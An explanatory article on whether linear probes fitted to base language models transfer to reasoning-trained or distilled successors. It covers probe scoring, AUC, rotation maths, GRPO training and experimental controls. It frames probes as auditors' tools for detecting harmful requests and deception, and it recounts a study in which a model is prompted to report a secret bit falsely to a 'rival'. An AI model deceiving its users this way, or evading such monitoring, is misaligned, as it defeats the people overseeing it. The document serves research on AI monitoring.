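# Transfer of linear probes from base models to reasoning-trained models

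## Probes, base models and reasoning training

A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model to predict some property of the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is false or a request is harmful. Researchers fit each probe to one particular model. Many developers now take a *base model*, which has been pretrained on text but not trained further, and train it to reason at length before it answers. A probe fitted to the base model transfers if it still works on the reasoning-trained model.

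Suppose a researcher feeds Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta with eight billion parameters, several hundred statements like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" and "The city of Hanoi is in Poland", records the numbers inside the model for each, and fits a probe that separates the false statements from the true ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the same base model on about 800,000 example responses, most of them worked-out reasoning, to produce a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researcher can run new statements through this second model and apply the old probe unchanged. The probe may still rank the false statements above the true ones. If it fails, the second model may have lost any simple internal mark of falsehood, or it may have kept one that the old probe no longer picks up. Fitting a new probe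 to the second model helps to tell these apart.

### What a linear probe measures

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token is called an *activation*. In Llama-3.1-8B, each activation has 4,096 entries.

Most probes take their activations from the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a channel through which all layers communicate. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. They point out that the stream has no preferred axes. If one rotated it, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would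 behave exactly as before, but a probe fitted before the rotation would generally break. Real training does not rotate the whole model in this way, since it starts from the base model's weights and adjusts them step by step. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat a broken probe as proof that the model has lost a concept.

The probe itself is one line of arithmetic. It gives an activation $x$ the score

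$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights, one per entry of $x$, and $b$ is a constant offset. A positive score means "false statement", a negative one "true statement". In a toy model with two numbers per activation, take $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The activation $(1.5, 0.5)$ scores $3 - 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$. Now move the activation by $(1, 2)$, to $(2.5, 2.5)$. The score is $5 - 2.5 - 1$, which is 1.5 again, because the move runs at a right angle to $w$. As Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a probe registers only the component of an activation that lies along $w$. With 4,096 entries there are 4,095 independent directions in which training can move the activations without changing the score at all.

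Researchers usually find $w$ in one of two ways. Logistic regression passes the score through an S-shaped function to get a probability, then adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that the probabilities fit the training labels as well as possible. The *difference of means* method requires no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones and uses the result as $w$.

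Difference of means is cruder than logistic regression, but it can estimate the truth direction better. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) imagine a model that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, where the two directions are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts $w$ away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. This improves classification on the training data but makes $w$ a worse estimate of the truth direction. Difference of means avoids the tilt in this example. In their experiments it classified about as well as logistic regression, and altering activations along the directions it found had more influence on the model's answers. For test data that closely resemble the training data, they restore the correction for interference by multiplying by the inverse of the covariance matrix.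 The choice of method might also matter for transfer, because logistic regression tunes a probe to the overlaps between features in one model, and further training could change those overlaps.

Most studies grade a probe by its *AUC*, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Suppose a probe for falsehood gives three false statements the scores 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4, and three true statements 0.6, −0.3 and −1.2. The false statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a false and a true statement, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 5 to all six would leave it at 0.89, even though they would then all be above zero and the probe would classify every statement as false.

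### Early probing work

Probing predates the language models it is now used to study. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer in image classifiers, without affecting the networks themselves. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers, with almost no increases along the way. They also probed a small digit-recognition network before it had any training, and its random features already cut the error from 8% to 2%. A probe can therefore succeed on information that didn't come from training, and its success alone is no evidence that the network uses that information.

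By 2023 several groups had fitted probes for truth to language models, and critics had found that some of these failed on statements containing the word "not". Marks and Tegmark responded with deliberately simple datasets of cities and their countries, Spanish words and their translations, comparisons of numbers, and negated versions of some of these. The negated statements help distinguish truth from likelihood, which are easy to confuse. For city statements without negation, the probability that LLaMA-2-70B (a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta) assigned to a statement had a correlation of 0.85 with its truth. For the negated ones the correlation was −0.63, because the model assigns France the highest probability of any country after "The city of Paris is not in". A probe fitted only to statements without negation could therefore appear to track truth while tracking something closer to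 likelihood.

They found clear linear structure for truth in the larger models, but the structure sometimes differed between kinds of statement. In the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction. These experiments transferred probes between datasets within a single model. Neither work tested transfer between models.

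### Three routes to a reasoning-trained model

*Post-training* is everything a developer does to a base model after pretraining. The oldest standard method is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer collects example responses and trains the model to imitate them by predicting them token by token. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model instead writes its own attempts at a problem, an automatic check grades them, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name for a method that follows the usual procedure of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaces the reward model, a network that predicts human preferences, with a verification function. Earlier work had already made this replacement, but only for mathematics.

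The most direct route is to apply RLVR to the base model without any intermediate training. Guo and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base this way. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer (or code that passed its tests) and to putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

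The algorithm behind this is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model writes a group of attempts, sixteen in the case of R1-Zero, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. If four of the sixteen attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successes and lowers it for the failures, with a cap on how much any one update can gain from changing those probabilities. The older method, PPO, needs a second network of about the same size to estimate how well an attempt should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

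Many versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For R1-Zero, this penalty constrained drift only weakly because it was small and the developers replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. The penalty applies to the probabilities of output text, not directly to the activations that probes read. The GRPO and SFT objectives have no terms for activations, so neither is designed to keep a probe working.

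Some reasoning models go through a longer training process that starts with imitation. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI whose reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, went through SFT on long reasoning traces, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. DPO trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one not, and needs no separate reward model (*Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, 2026). DeepSeek-R1 went through four stages: SFT on a few thousand examples, reinforcement learning, SFT again on the 800,000 examples, and a last round of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards with rewards from models of human preference.

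Comparing only the first and last models on such a route doesn't show which stage changed how a concept is represented. The Olmo 3 release helps because it includes the models from the intermediate stages, along with RL-Zero versions that went straight from the base model to RLVR. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used thirteen of these 7-billion-parameter models to trace a change in behaviour to particular stages, and the same could be done with probes. The Olmo 3 Instruct models are a poor control group for reasoning training. They answer without reasoning aloud, but their SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, which had already had reasoning training.

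*Distillation* means fine-tuning a model on text that a stronger model wrote. Guo and colleagues made the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models this way, using only SFT, with two to three passes over the 800,000 examples. The name misleads people because R1 itself was trained with reinforcement learning and the distilled models were not. A probe result on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is therefore evidence about learning to imitate reasoning, not about RLVR. The largest of the distilled models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is not a base model.

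Distilled models are common in this literature because distillation takes little compute and works well for small models. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model from Alibaba, with large-scale reinforcement learning, and it reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. The distilled model built on the same base reached 72.6%.

Some base models have already been trained on reasoning text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put thinking traces into the last part of Olmo 3's base training, and Guo and colleagues write that the mathematics and code in DeepSeek-V3-Base's training data included a good deal of reasoning text. If a probe transfers from such a base model to its reasoning-trained version, part of the reason may be that the base model was already partly trained to reason.

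### Why the answer matters

The scientific question is what reasoning training does to a model. It plainly changes behaviour. Over the course of R1-Zero's training, words like "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent in its output. Guo and colleagues think the potential was already in the pretrained model and that reinforcement learning drew it out. If so, one would expect the base model's concepts to survive, with the new reasoning built on top of them. But a model with thousands of tokens to work through a question could also come to handle truth or harm quite differently, and its output alone does not show which has happened. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for post-training in general. They compared base models with SFT and instruction-tuned versions and found that the answer varied by concept, but they did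 not include models trained to reason at length.

If probes transfer, auditors can avoid refitting them for every successor model. Running a probe takes only one matrix multiplication per input, and fitting one takes a few hundred labelled examples, according to Tsatsos. Refitting means gathering labels, extracting activations and fitting the probe again. This is inconvenient but feasible for harmful requests, because the same labelled prompts work for any model. It is harder for concepts that concern the model's own conduct, such as deception, because the auditor may need examples of the new model deceiving someone.

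Reusing the old probe avoids all this if the successor keeps the base model's representation closely enough for the probe to still separate the classes. Tsatsos calls this the preserved-representation assumption. Earlier studies give it some support, since they found that fine-tuning mostly adds to the computations already in a model. But distillation on hundreds of thousands of long transcripts is more extensive training than those studies examined. If the assumption is false, an auditor who relies on it may get no warning, because the old probe will still produce a score for every input, whether or not the score is meaningful.

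## How a probe is tested on another model, and what the numbers mean

A transfer test yields three AUCs: one for the old probe on its own model, one for the old probe on the later model, and, for comparison, one for a new probe fitted to the later model. Researchers take the most care to keep everything except the model the same.

### Running the test

Tsatsos's experiments on harmful requests are a good template. The labelled prompts came from XSTest, a set of 450 in which safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words. For example, it includes a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. Tsatsos fed each prompt to the base model and its successor as raw text, without the usual chat-formatting markers. Models in the same family share a tokeniser, so both received the same tokens. Tsatsos then averaged each model's activations at a given layer over the last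 eight tokens of the prompt.

The researcher then standardises each coordinate $j$ of the activation by subtracting its mean $m_j$ over the base model's training prompts and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_j$, so that no coordinate dominates the fit merely because its values are large. The numbers $m_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are part of the probe, along with $w$ and $b$, and a frozen probe keeps all four on the later model. For the refitted probe, the researcher uses the same layer and training prompts but recomputes all four from the later model's activations. The refitted probe's score serves as a ceiling, an estimate of how well any linear probe could do at that layer of the later model with that data.

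The choice of layer and the way prompts are split could both make transfer look better than it is. Trying every layer and keeping the one with the best test score will overstate the transfer, so Tsatsos chose the layer using only training prompts. With a random split, a probe could score well just because some test prompts were near-copies of training prompts, so each test prompt belonged to a type (such as homonyms or historical events) that was absent from training.

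*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and instead standardises each version with its own means and standard deviations. In terms of raw activations, the weight on coordinate $j$ is $w_j/\sigma_j$, so using the later model's $\sigma_j$ changes the probe's direction slightly if some coordinates have spread out more than others. Using the later model's means also recentres the activations. The results are not quite interchangeable with Tsatsos's, because Laubrock's convention tests whether the relationship between the standardised coordinates and the concept survived training, while Tsatsos's tests the more practical question of what happens to an auditor who changes nothing.

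It also helps to know how robust the probe was in the base model. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) fits a truth probe to statements about translations, number comparisons, general facts and cities, and checks that it generalises within the original model before applying it to fine-tuned versions. If a truth probe already fails on new topics in the base model, its failure on a successor is weak evidence about what training did.

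### Reading the scores together

If both the old and refitted probes work, the later model still represents the concept close enough to the old direction for the old probe to be useful. If only the refitted probe works, the concept is still linearly readable, but in a different direction. If neither works, the concept is no longer linearly readable at that layer and token position. It might still be readable at another layer or token position, or with a nonlinear probe, so this result alone doesn't show that the model has lost the concept.

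The ceiling is only an estimate, and a frozen probe can exceed it. Tsatsos trained the frozen and refitted probes on XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, a second set of prompts kept out of training. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the frozen probe reached an AUC of about 0.76 and the refitted probe 0.735. The refitted probe apparently learned something from XSTest that did not apply to OR-Bench.

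A probe can also transfer simply because training barely moved the activations. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) measures this movement as drift, which is one minus the average cosine between the two models' activations for the same input. A successful transfer with near-zero drift is weak evidence that probes generally still work after training.

Partial transfer is the hardest result to interpret. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list pairing entities with tasks, then some distracting text, then a question about one entity. They used a probe to recover the right task from the model's activations, and measured its accuracy during a public run that applied reinforcement learning on code directly to the Olmo 3 base model. The frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted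 at each step fell to 0.792.

Refitting thus recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe lost, or about half. Ravulapalli and Chadha say explicitly that the comparison does not support attributing the recovered half to rotation and the other half to lost information. A refitted probe can fall short even if no information has been lost, because it has too few examples or too strong a penalty on its weights. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the same paper reports no detected trend in refitted accuracy elsewhere on the same run. Retraining seems to recover more of the loss after other model updates. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites a result by Duan in which it recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that frozen probes had lost, over 42 comparisons.

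Refitting can even produce a difference when the model has not changed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For each of 14 wordings of the system prompt, Jayabahu fitted truth probes on the ally trials and tested them on the rival trials, keeping the model's weights the same. The refitted probes had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single frozen probe, fitted under a fifteenth wording, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. In the most extreme case, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified the held-out ally trials perfectly.

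In the ally trials, the true bit is always the same as the bit the model is supposed to say, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either one, and we can't tell which from those trials alone. In the rival trials the two bits are opposites, so a probe that tracks what the model is supposed to say ranks almost everything backwards.

Freezing a probe doesn't solve every problem either. Jayabahu fitted a direction on prompts that state the bit, then applied it without refitting to prompts from which a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B had to work the bit out. Its score fell to 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu sensibly recommends reporting both the frozen and refitted scores.

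### Four ways a concept can change

The activations for true and false statements can be pictured as two clouds of points. Training could turn the line between the clouds (rotation), move both clouds by the same amount (shift), bring them closer together without making either tighter (shrinking), or merge them completely (loss). Real training can do several of these at once, but considering them separately makes it easier to see what each measurement detects.

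| Change | Frozen probe's AUC | Cosine between old and new directions | Refitted probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation at a fixed distance | falls | falls | unchanged |
| Shift | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Shrinking | falls | unchanged | falls by the same amount |
| Loss | 0.5 | close to 0 | 0.5 |

Shifting every activation by a vector $c$ adds the same number, $w \cdot c$, to every score, which leaves the AUC unchanged. Subtracting one class mean from the other cancels $c$, so the direction does not change either. None of the three measurements detects a shift, even though it can push most harmless prompts over a fixed threshold, making them false positives.

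Loss can look like rotation to a researcher who checks only the cosine. Once the two clouds of activations have merged, the difference between their sample means is only noise and points in an arbitrary direction. Two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the researcher would report a rotation of nearly 90° even though there is no longer any direction to rotate. The refitted probe distinguishes the two cases, because it would work after a rotation and fail after a loss.

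### How much accuracy a rotation should cost

We can calculate the effect of a rotation exactly in a simple reference case. Suppose a probe's scores for the negative class follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and its scores for the positive class follow the same distribution shifted up by $d'\sigma$. The quantity $d'$ (read "d-prime"), from signal detection theory, is the distance between the class means, measured in standard deviations.

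Draw one example from each class and subtract the negative score from the positive one. The difference is also normal, with mean $d'\sigma$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero, so

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC}),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

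Suppose the two classes are round clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and the base model's probe points from one centre to the other. In the later model, the line between the centres has turned by an angle $\theta$. Projected onto the old probe, the distance between the centres shrinks from $d'\sigma$ to $d'\sigma\cos\theta$, but the spread of the scores stays at $\sigma$ because the clouds are round. The frozen probe's separation is therefore $d'\cos\theta$, and its AUC is $\Phi(d'\cos\theta/\sqrt{2})$.

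A probe with an AUC of 0.93 has a $d'$ of about 2.09. A rotation of 35° multiplies $d'$ by the cosine of the angle, 0.82, which reduces it to 1.71 and the AUC to about 0.89, a small loss for such a large angle. A rotation of 63°, with a cosine of 0.45, reduces $d'$ to 0.94 and the AUC to about 0.75. At 90° the probe performs at chance, and beyond 90° it ranks the classes backwards.

The same formula shows why the refitted probe is needed. A 60° rotation halves the separation along the old probe, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5, and so does halving the distance between the classes. Either change lowers the frozen probe's AUC from 0.93 to 0.77. A refitted probe's AUC would return to 0.93 after the rotation but stay at 0.77 after the distance was halved.

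Near the top of its scale, the AUC is a poor measure of separation. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 has a $d'$ of about 4.4 and would still have an AUC of 0.99 after a 35° rotation. An AUC of exactly 1 would mean an infinite $d'$, so Laubrock caps the AUC at $1 - 1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of examples in the smaller class. The highest possible $d'$ is therefore 3.64 with 100 pairs of statements and 4.54 with 748 pairs. Differences between models close to these limits are compressed or invisible.

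Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning (GRPO) on grade-school mathematics. The direction separating reasoning problems from factual questions had an average cosine of about 0.45 between the two models, but refitted probes still reached an AUC of 1.00. Nabi did not score a frozen probe. With 200 examples per class, Laubrock's cap would put $d'$ at 3.97, and the formula would then give a frozen probe an AUC of about 0.90, or higher if the classes were further apart than the cap allows. The old probe's AUC might therefore have dropped fairly little on this task despite the low cosine.

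### Why a real probe can lose less

The calculation from 0.93 to 0.89 assumed that the line from one class to the other turned without getting longer. Training could also turn the line by adding a new difference between the classes at a right angle to the old one, which would lengthen it.

Suppose that in the base model the class means differ by $(2, 0)$, with a spread of 1 in both coordinates, and that the probe is $w = (1, 0)$. In the later model the means differ by $(2, 1.4)$, so the direction between them has rotated by 35°. The distance along $w$ is still 2, so the frozen probe's AUC is still 0.92. A refitted probe can also use the second coordinate, which gives it a separation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.4^2} = 2.44$ and an AUC of 0.96. The frozen probe gets 82% of that separation, which is the cosine of 35°. The cosine rule therefore gives a probe's share of the *later* model's separation, and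 it predicts a fall from the old AUC only if the total separation has stayed the same.

The share can also exceed the cosine, because real activations vary more in some directions than in others. If both classes in the example instead have a spread of 5 along the second coordinate, the new difference of 1.4 is small compared with the noise, and the best refitted probe reaches a separation of only 2.02. The frozen probe keeps 99% of this, although the angle between the mean differences is still 35°. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that a direction along which the class means lie far apart can still separate the classes poorly if the activations also vary a lot along it within each class, so a good probe puts little weight on it. A cosine weighted by the covariance of the activations accounts for this.

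In Tsatsos's four distilled models, the frozen probe kept more of the separation than the cosine predicted. But if training increases the spread along $w$, the frozen probe will do worse than the formula predicts.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, work out more generally what two models must share for a probe to transfer. They first consider two models whose scores for every possible next token match on every input. In the first model, a matrix $\Lambda$ turns the final-layer activation $h$ into these scores, $\Lambda h$. Lee and Kondor prove that, if the activations span the whole space and both output matrices have full rank, the second model's activations must be $Mh$ for some invertible matrix $M$, and its output matrix must be $\Lambda M^{-1}$. The $M$ and $M^{-1}$ cancel, so the outputs agree. If the output layer also has a constant offset, the activations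 can differ by a constant vector too, which makes the map between them affine.

The old weights $w$ will generally give wrong scores on $Mh$, just as they would after a rotation of the residual stream. But a linear probe with weights $(M^{-1})^\top w$ always reproduces every old score exactly. If a refitted linear probe fails despite ample data, the change in the model is more than a linear change of coordinates. The proof covers only the final layer, and Lee and Kondor note that middle layers, where most researchers place their probes, may be less constrained. The proof also assumes that the two models behave identically, which isn't true of a reasoning-trained model and its base model, although Lee and Kondor also prove approximate versions for models that roughly agree.

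Lee and Kondor then ask how much of the activation space has to match between the two models. Stack the weights of several probes as the rows of a matrix $W$. Any change $v$ to an activation with $Wv = 0$ leaves every probe's score unchanged, so the two models can differ in those directions without affecting the scores. Lee and Kondor call the space of these directions the probe-invisible subspace.

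They used this idea to move eleven safety-related probes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to Mistral-7B, a model from a different company. The method first fits a map between the two models' visible directions using unlabelled text, so the probes were not frozen in the sense used above. The same pair of models can evidently preserve one concept much better than another, since the toxicity probe's AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.926 and the jailbreak probe's from 0.974 to 0.669. On a randomly initialised model, the two probes scored 0.580 and 0.522.

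### Pitfalls in measuring rotation

A cosine depends on choices that papers don't always report, including the scale of the coordinates. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in transformer language models a few coordinates with large means and high variance dominate the cosine. For example, the vectors $(1, 0, 100)$ and $(0, 1, 100)$ have a cosine of 0.9999, even though only their third coordinates match. Dividing that coordinate by 100 lowers the cosine to 0.5. The paper corrects for this by standardising every coordinate.

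Tsatsos compared three conventions for computing the cosine between the two models' probe directions. The main one divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations, which puts the two directions in the same coordinate system. Dividing each model's activations by its own standard deviations changed the cosines by at most 0.013. Raw cosines, computed without either scaling, were erratic. For one pair of models they ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were held out, and Tsatsos declined to interpret them. A raw cosine from another study should not be compared with a standardised one.

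Noise can also make a direction appear to rotate, because a direction estimated from a few hundred examples would change slightly with different examples, even in the same model. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured this by splitting each concept's examples in half and computing a difference-of-means direction from each half. In seven base models the two directions had an average cosine of 0.970, which is an angle of 14°. In Gemma-2-2B the cosine was only 0.760, or 41°. Using all the examples would give steadier estimates, but Henry took these measurements at the layer where the classes separate best, and other layers may well be noisier. Any claim that training rotated a direction therefore needs a baseline like this for the same model. Tsatsos corrected for noise using a split-half method, which changed the cosines by no more than 0.03.

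The weights of fitted probes are even less stable than differences of means. With 450 prompts and 4,096 coordinates, many directions almost always separate the training examples perfectly, and the penalty on the weights largely determines which one the fit returns. Nabi computed a difference of means and a logistic regression at each layer of Qwen3-0.6B. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.85 across layers but fell to around 0.73 in the middle layers, where both directions had an AUC at or near 1. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which studies how models handle the ranking of instructions, reports a more extreme case in Llama-3.1-8B. Its three fitting methods all separated the classes cleanly, but the average absolute cosines between pairs of their directions were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30. The lowest is only slightly higher than expected for random directions.

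A low cosine between an old probe's weights and a new probe's weights does not by itself show that the model changed. Tsatsos treats these cosines as lower bounds on agreement and measures rotation with differences of means instead. Comparing probe weights is least informative on easy tasks, because more directions work as probes.

Differences in prompt format can also be mistaken for effects of training. Base models normally continue plain text, while reasoning models usually expect a chat format, often with a marker that opens a block of reasoning. If each model gets its usual format, the activations differ partly because the tokens differ. Laubrock therefore draws conclusions about post-training only from identical raw prompts, and labels comparisons between formats as confounded. But the post-trained model then runs outside the format it was trained on, so a good result on raw prompts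 might not hold in normal use, let alone on the thousands of tokens of reasoning that the model writes for itself.

Tokens at the same position are not always comparable across models. Jayabahu points out that the header before a reply is several tokens long in Llama's chat format and short in Gemma's, so the third token from the end is a different kind of token in each. It may also matter whether a probe reads the tokens of a statement or the tokens after it. Laubrock swapped activations between base models and their SFT versions to find where SFT had changed their judgments about whether a human or an AI wrote a text. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the positions after the text transferred the change, but swapping them at the text itself did not. A probe on the text and a probe on the tokens after it could therefore give different results for the same pair of models.

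### Controls

An angle of 30° is hard to interpret without knowing how far other directions moved. Tsatsos therefore built 38 control directions, using the same prompts and method but labels unrelated to safety. Of these, 35 came from the 35 ways to divide XSTest's eight groups of prompts into two sets of four. The other three came from labelling prompts by whether they began with "How", whether they contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether they were longer than the median. Distillation rotated the control directions about as much as it rotated the safety direction, so there was no sign that it affected the safety direction in particular. Nabi's study has no such comparison, and Nabi acknowledges that the low cosine could reflect a change that affected every direction equally.

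Another kind of control addresses the risk that a probe learns a task from its training labels instead of reading the answer from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) used one in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, which studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, ELMo's representations shouldn't encode them, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. They call the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task *selectivity*.

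A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network was 0.1 points better on the real task but much better at memorising. This is one of the better arguments for linear probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a way to check probes.

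*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random tags create an artificial task that a simple lookup table can solve without learned parameters. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probe was applied to a randomly initialised model, so the control score depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe. This matters for transfer tests because they compare two models. Hewitt and Liang found that ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer may have been more accurate because it makes the identity of each word easier to read. A refitted probe could likewise improve after reasoning training for reasons unrelated to the concept.

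Most studies of truth or harm use a simpler check, in which they shuffle the labels and refit the probe. The score on held-out examples should then fall to chance. Nabi's fell to an AUC of 0.48, which rules out a leak between training and test data. This check doesn't show whether the real labels correlate with something superficial.

Text-only classifiers, which use the words of the prompt but none of the model's activations, address that problem. Nabi's first dataset compared competition mathematics with short factual questions, and prompt length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.994. After Nabi added more sources and matched the lengths, length alone gave an AUC of only 0.66, but a classifier based on word frequencies still reached 0.991, compared with 1.00 for the probe. Laubrock's baselines included word and character sequences, surface statistics such as sentence length and punctuation,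 and a probe on the average input embedding, which represents the text before any layer processes it.

This control matters more for transfer than for ordinary probing. Both models receive the same words, and any useful successor will still distinguish "bomb" from "bread", so a probe that mostly detects vocabulary is likely to transfer well even if training has changed the model's concept of harm. The best protection is to choose examples whose labels can't be guessed from their words, as XSTest tries to do for harm. For truth, Laubrock used Marks and Tegmark's matched pairs, in which a true and a false statement differ in a single fact, such as which country a city is in.

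## What reinforcement learning alone does to probes

Reinforcement learning sometimes barely changes a model's activations, and a frozen probe then works as well as before. In other runs the activations change more and the probe loses accuracy. RLVR on its own is the cleanest way to study this difference, because the model learns from its own attempts and never imitates text from a stronger model. Several of the experiments start from a model that had already gone through SFT or other post-training, so they are less clean.

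### Frozen probes after reinforcement learning

The smallest changes appeared in a preliminary run by Tsatsos, who fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models and applied them unchanged to versions that Zeng and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning alone (SimpleRL-Zoo, 2025). On the XSTest prompts, the activations of each base model and its trained version had an average cosine of at least 0.9998, or an angle of about one degree or less. The distance between them was 0.6% to 1.8% of their length. The directions from safe to unsafe prompts in the two models had a cosine of at least 0.999, and each probe's AUC changed by no more than 0.002. This fits the cosine rule, which predicts that a rotation this small would lower an AUC of 0.93 by only about 0.0002.

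The method could detect larger changes. In the same run, the activations of distilled models had average cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 with those of their base models, or angles of 16° to 38°.

Tsatsos left the reinforcement-learning checkpoints out of the main study because a model that has barely changed cannot show whether a probe survives change. That is a good reason not to generalise from them. The result still has some practical value, because an auditor who had been monitoring one of these base models could have kept the same probe for its successor. However, Tsatsos did not record which of SimpleRL-Zoo's three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B the run used.

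Ravulapalli and Chadha found a worse result in a longer run. Over the 2,400 steps of Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a coding run, the error rate of their frozen task probe rose from 14% to 29%. The probe's accuracy fell at every checkpoint, which suggests that the damage built up gradually rather than coming from one bad update.

The model also got worse at the task. With ten pairs in the prompt, it named the right task 59% of the time at the start of the run and 51% at the end. With 300 trials per checkpoint, the difference is about two standard errors. The paper's two conflicting results for refitted probes may come from different sets of checkpoints. The paper lists five checkpoints for this run, but a perfectly steady fall would need seven to give the reported p-value of 0.0004.

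This fall isn't directly comparable with the tiny changes in the SimpleRL-Zoo models. The harmful-request probe separates two classes, and its AUC depends only on how it ranks the prompts, which doesn't change if training shifts every activation by the same vector $c$. The task probe has a separate weight vector $w_k$ for each of 25 possible tasks and picks the task with the highest score. The same shift changes the score for task $k$ by $w_k \cdot c$, which differs from task to task. Suppose the right task scores 2.0 and the runner-up 1.6, and the shift adds 0.1 to the first and 0.7 to the second. The probe now picks the wrong task, with a score of 2.3 against 2.1. A shift can therefore lower this probe's accuracy without any rotation or loss of information, and recentring the activations might recover some of the lost accuracy.

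A frozen probe can even do better on the reinforcement-trained model than on the model it was trained on. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, studied Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines a few whole numbers to reach a target, such as making 62 from 97, 11 and 46 (97 − 46 + 11). They gave the model 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its success rate from 28.6% to 53.5%. The model had already had SFT on the puzzle, so the result doesn't show how probes transfer from a base model.

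Their probe uses the activation at the token that closes the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer that follows will be correct. Its AUC was 0.912 on the SFT model and improved to 0.953 when it was applied unchanged to the reinforcement-trained model. A probe refitted on the latter reached 0.982. Measured by $d'$, the frozen probe achieved about 80% of the refitted probe's separation (2.37 out of 2.97).

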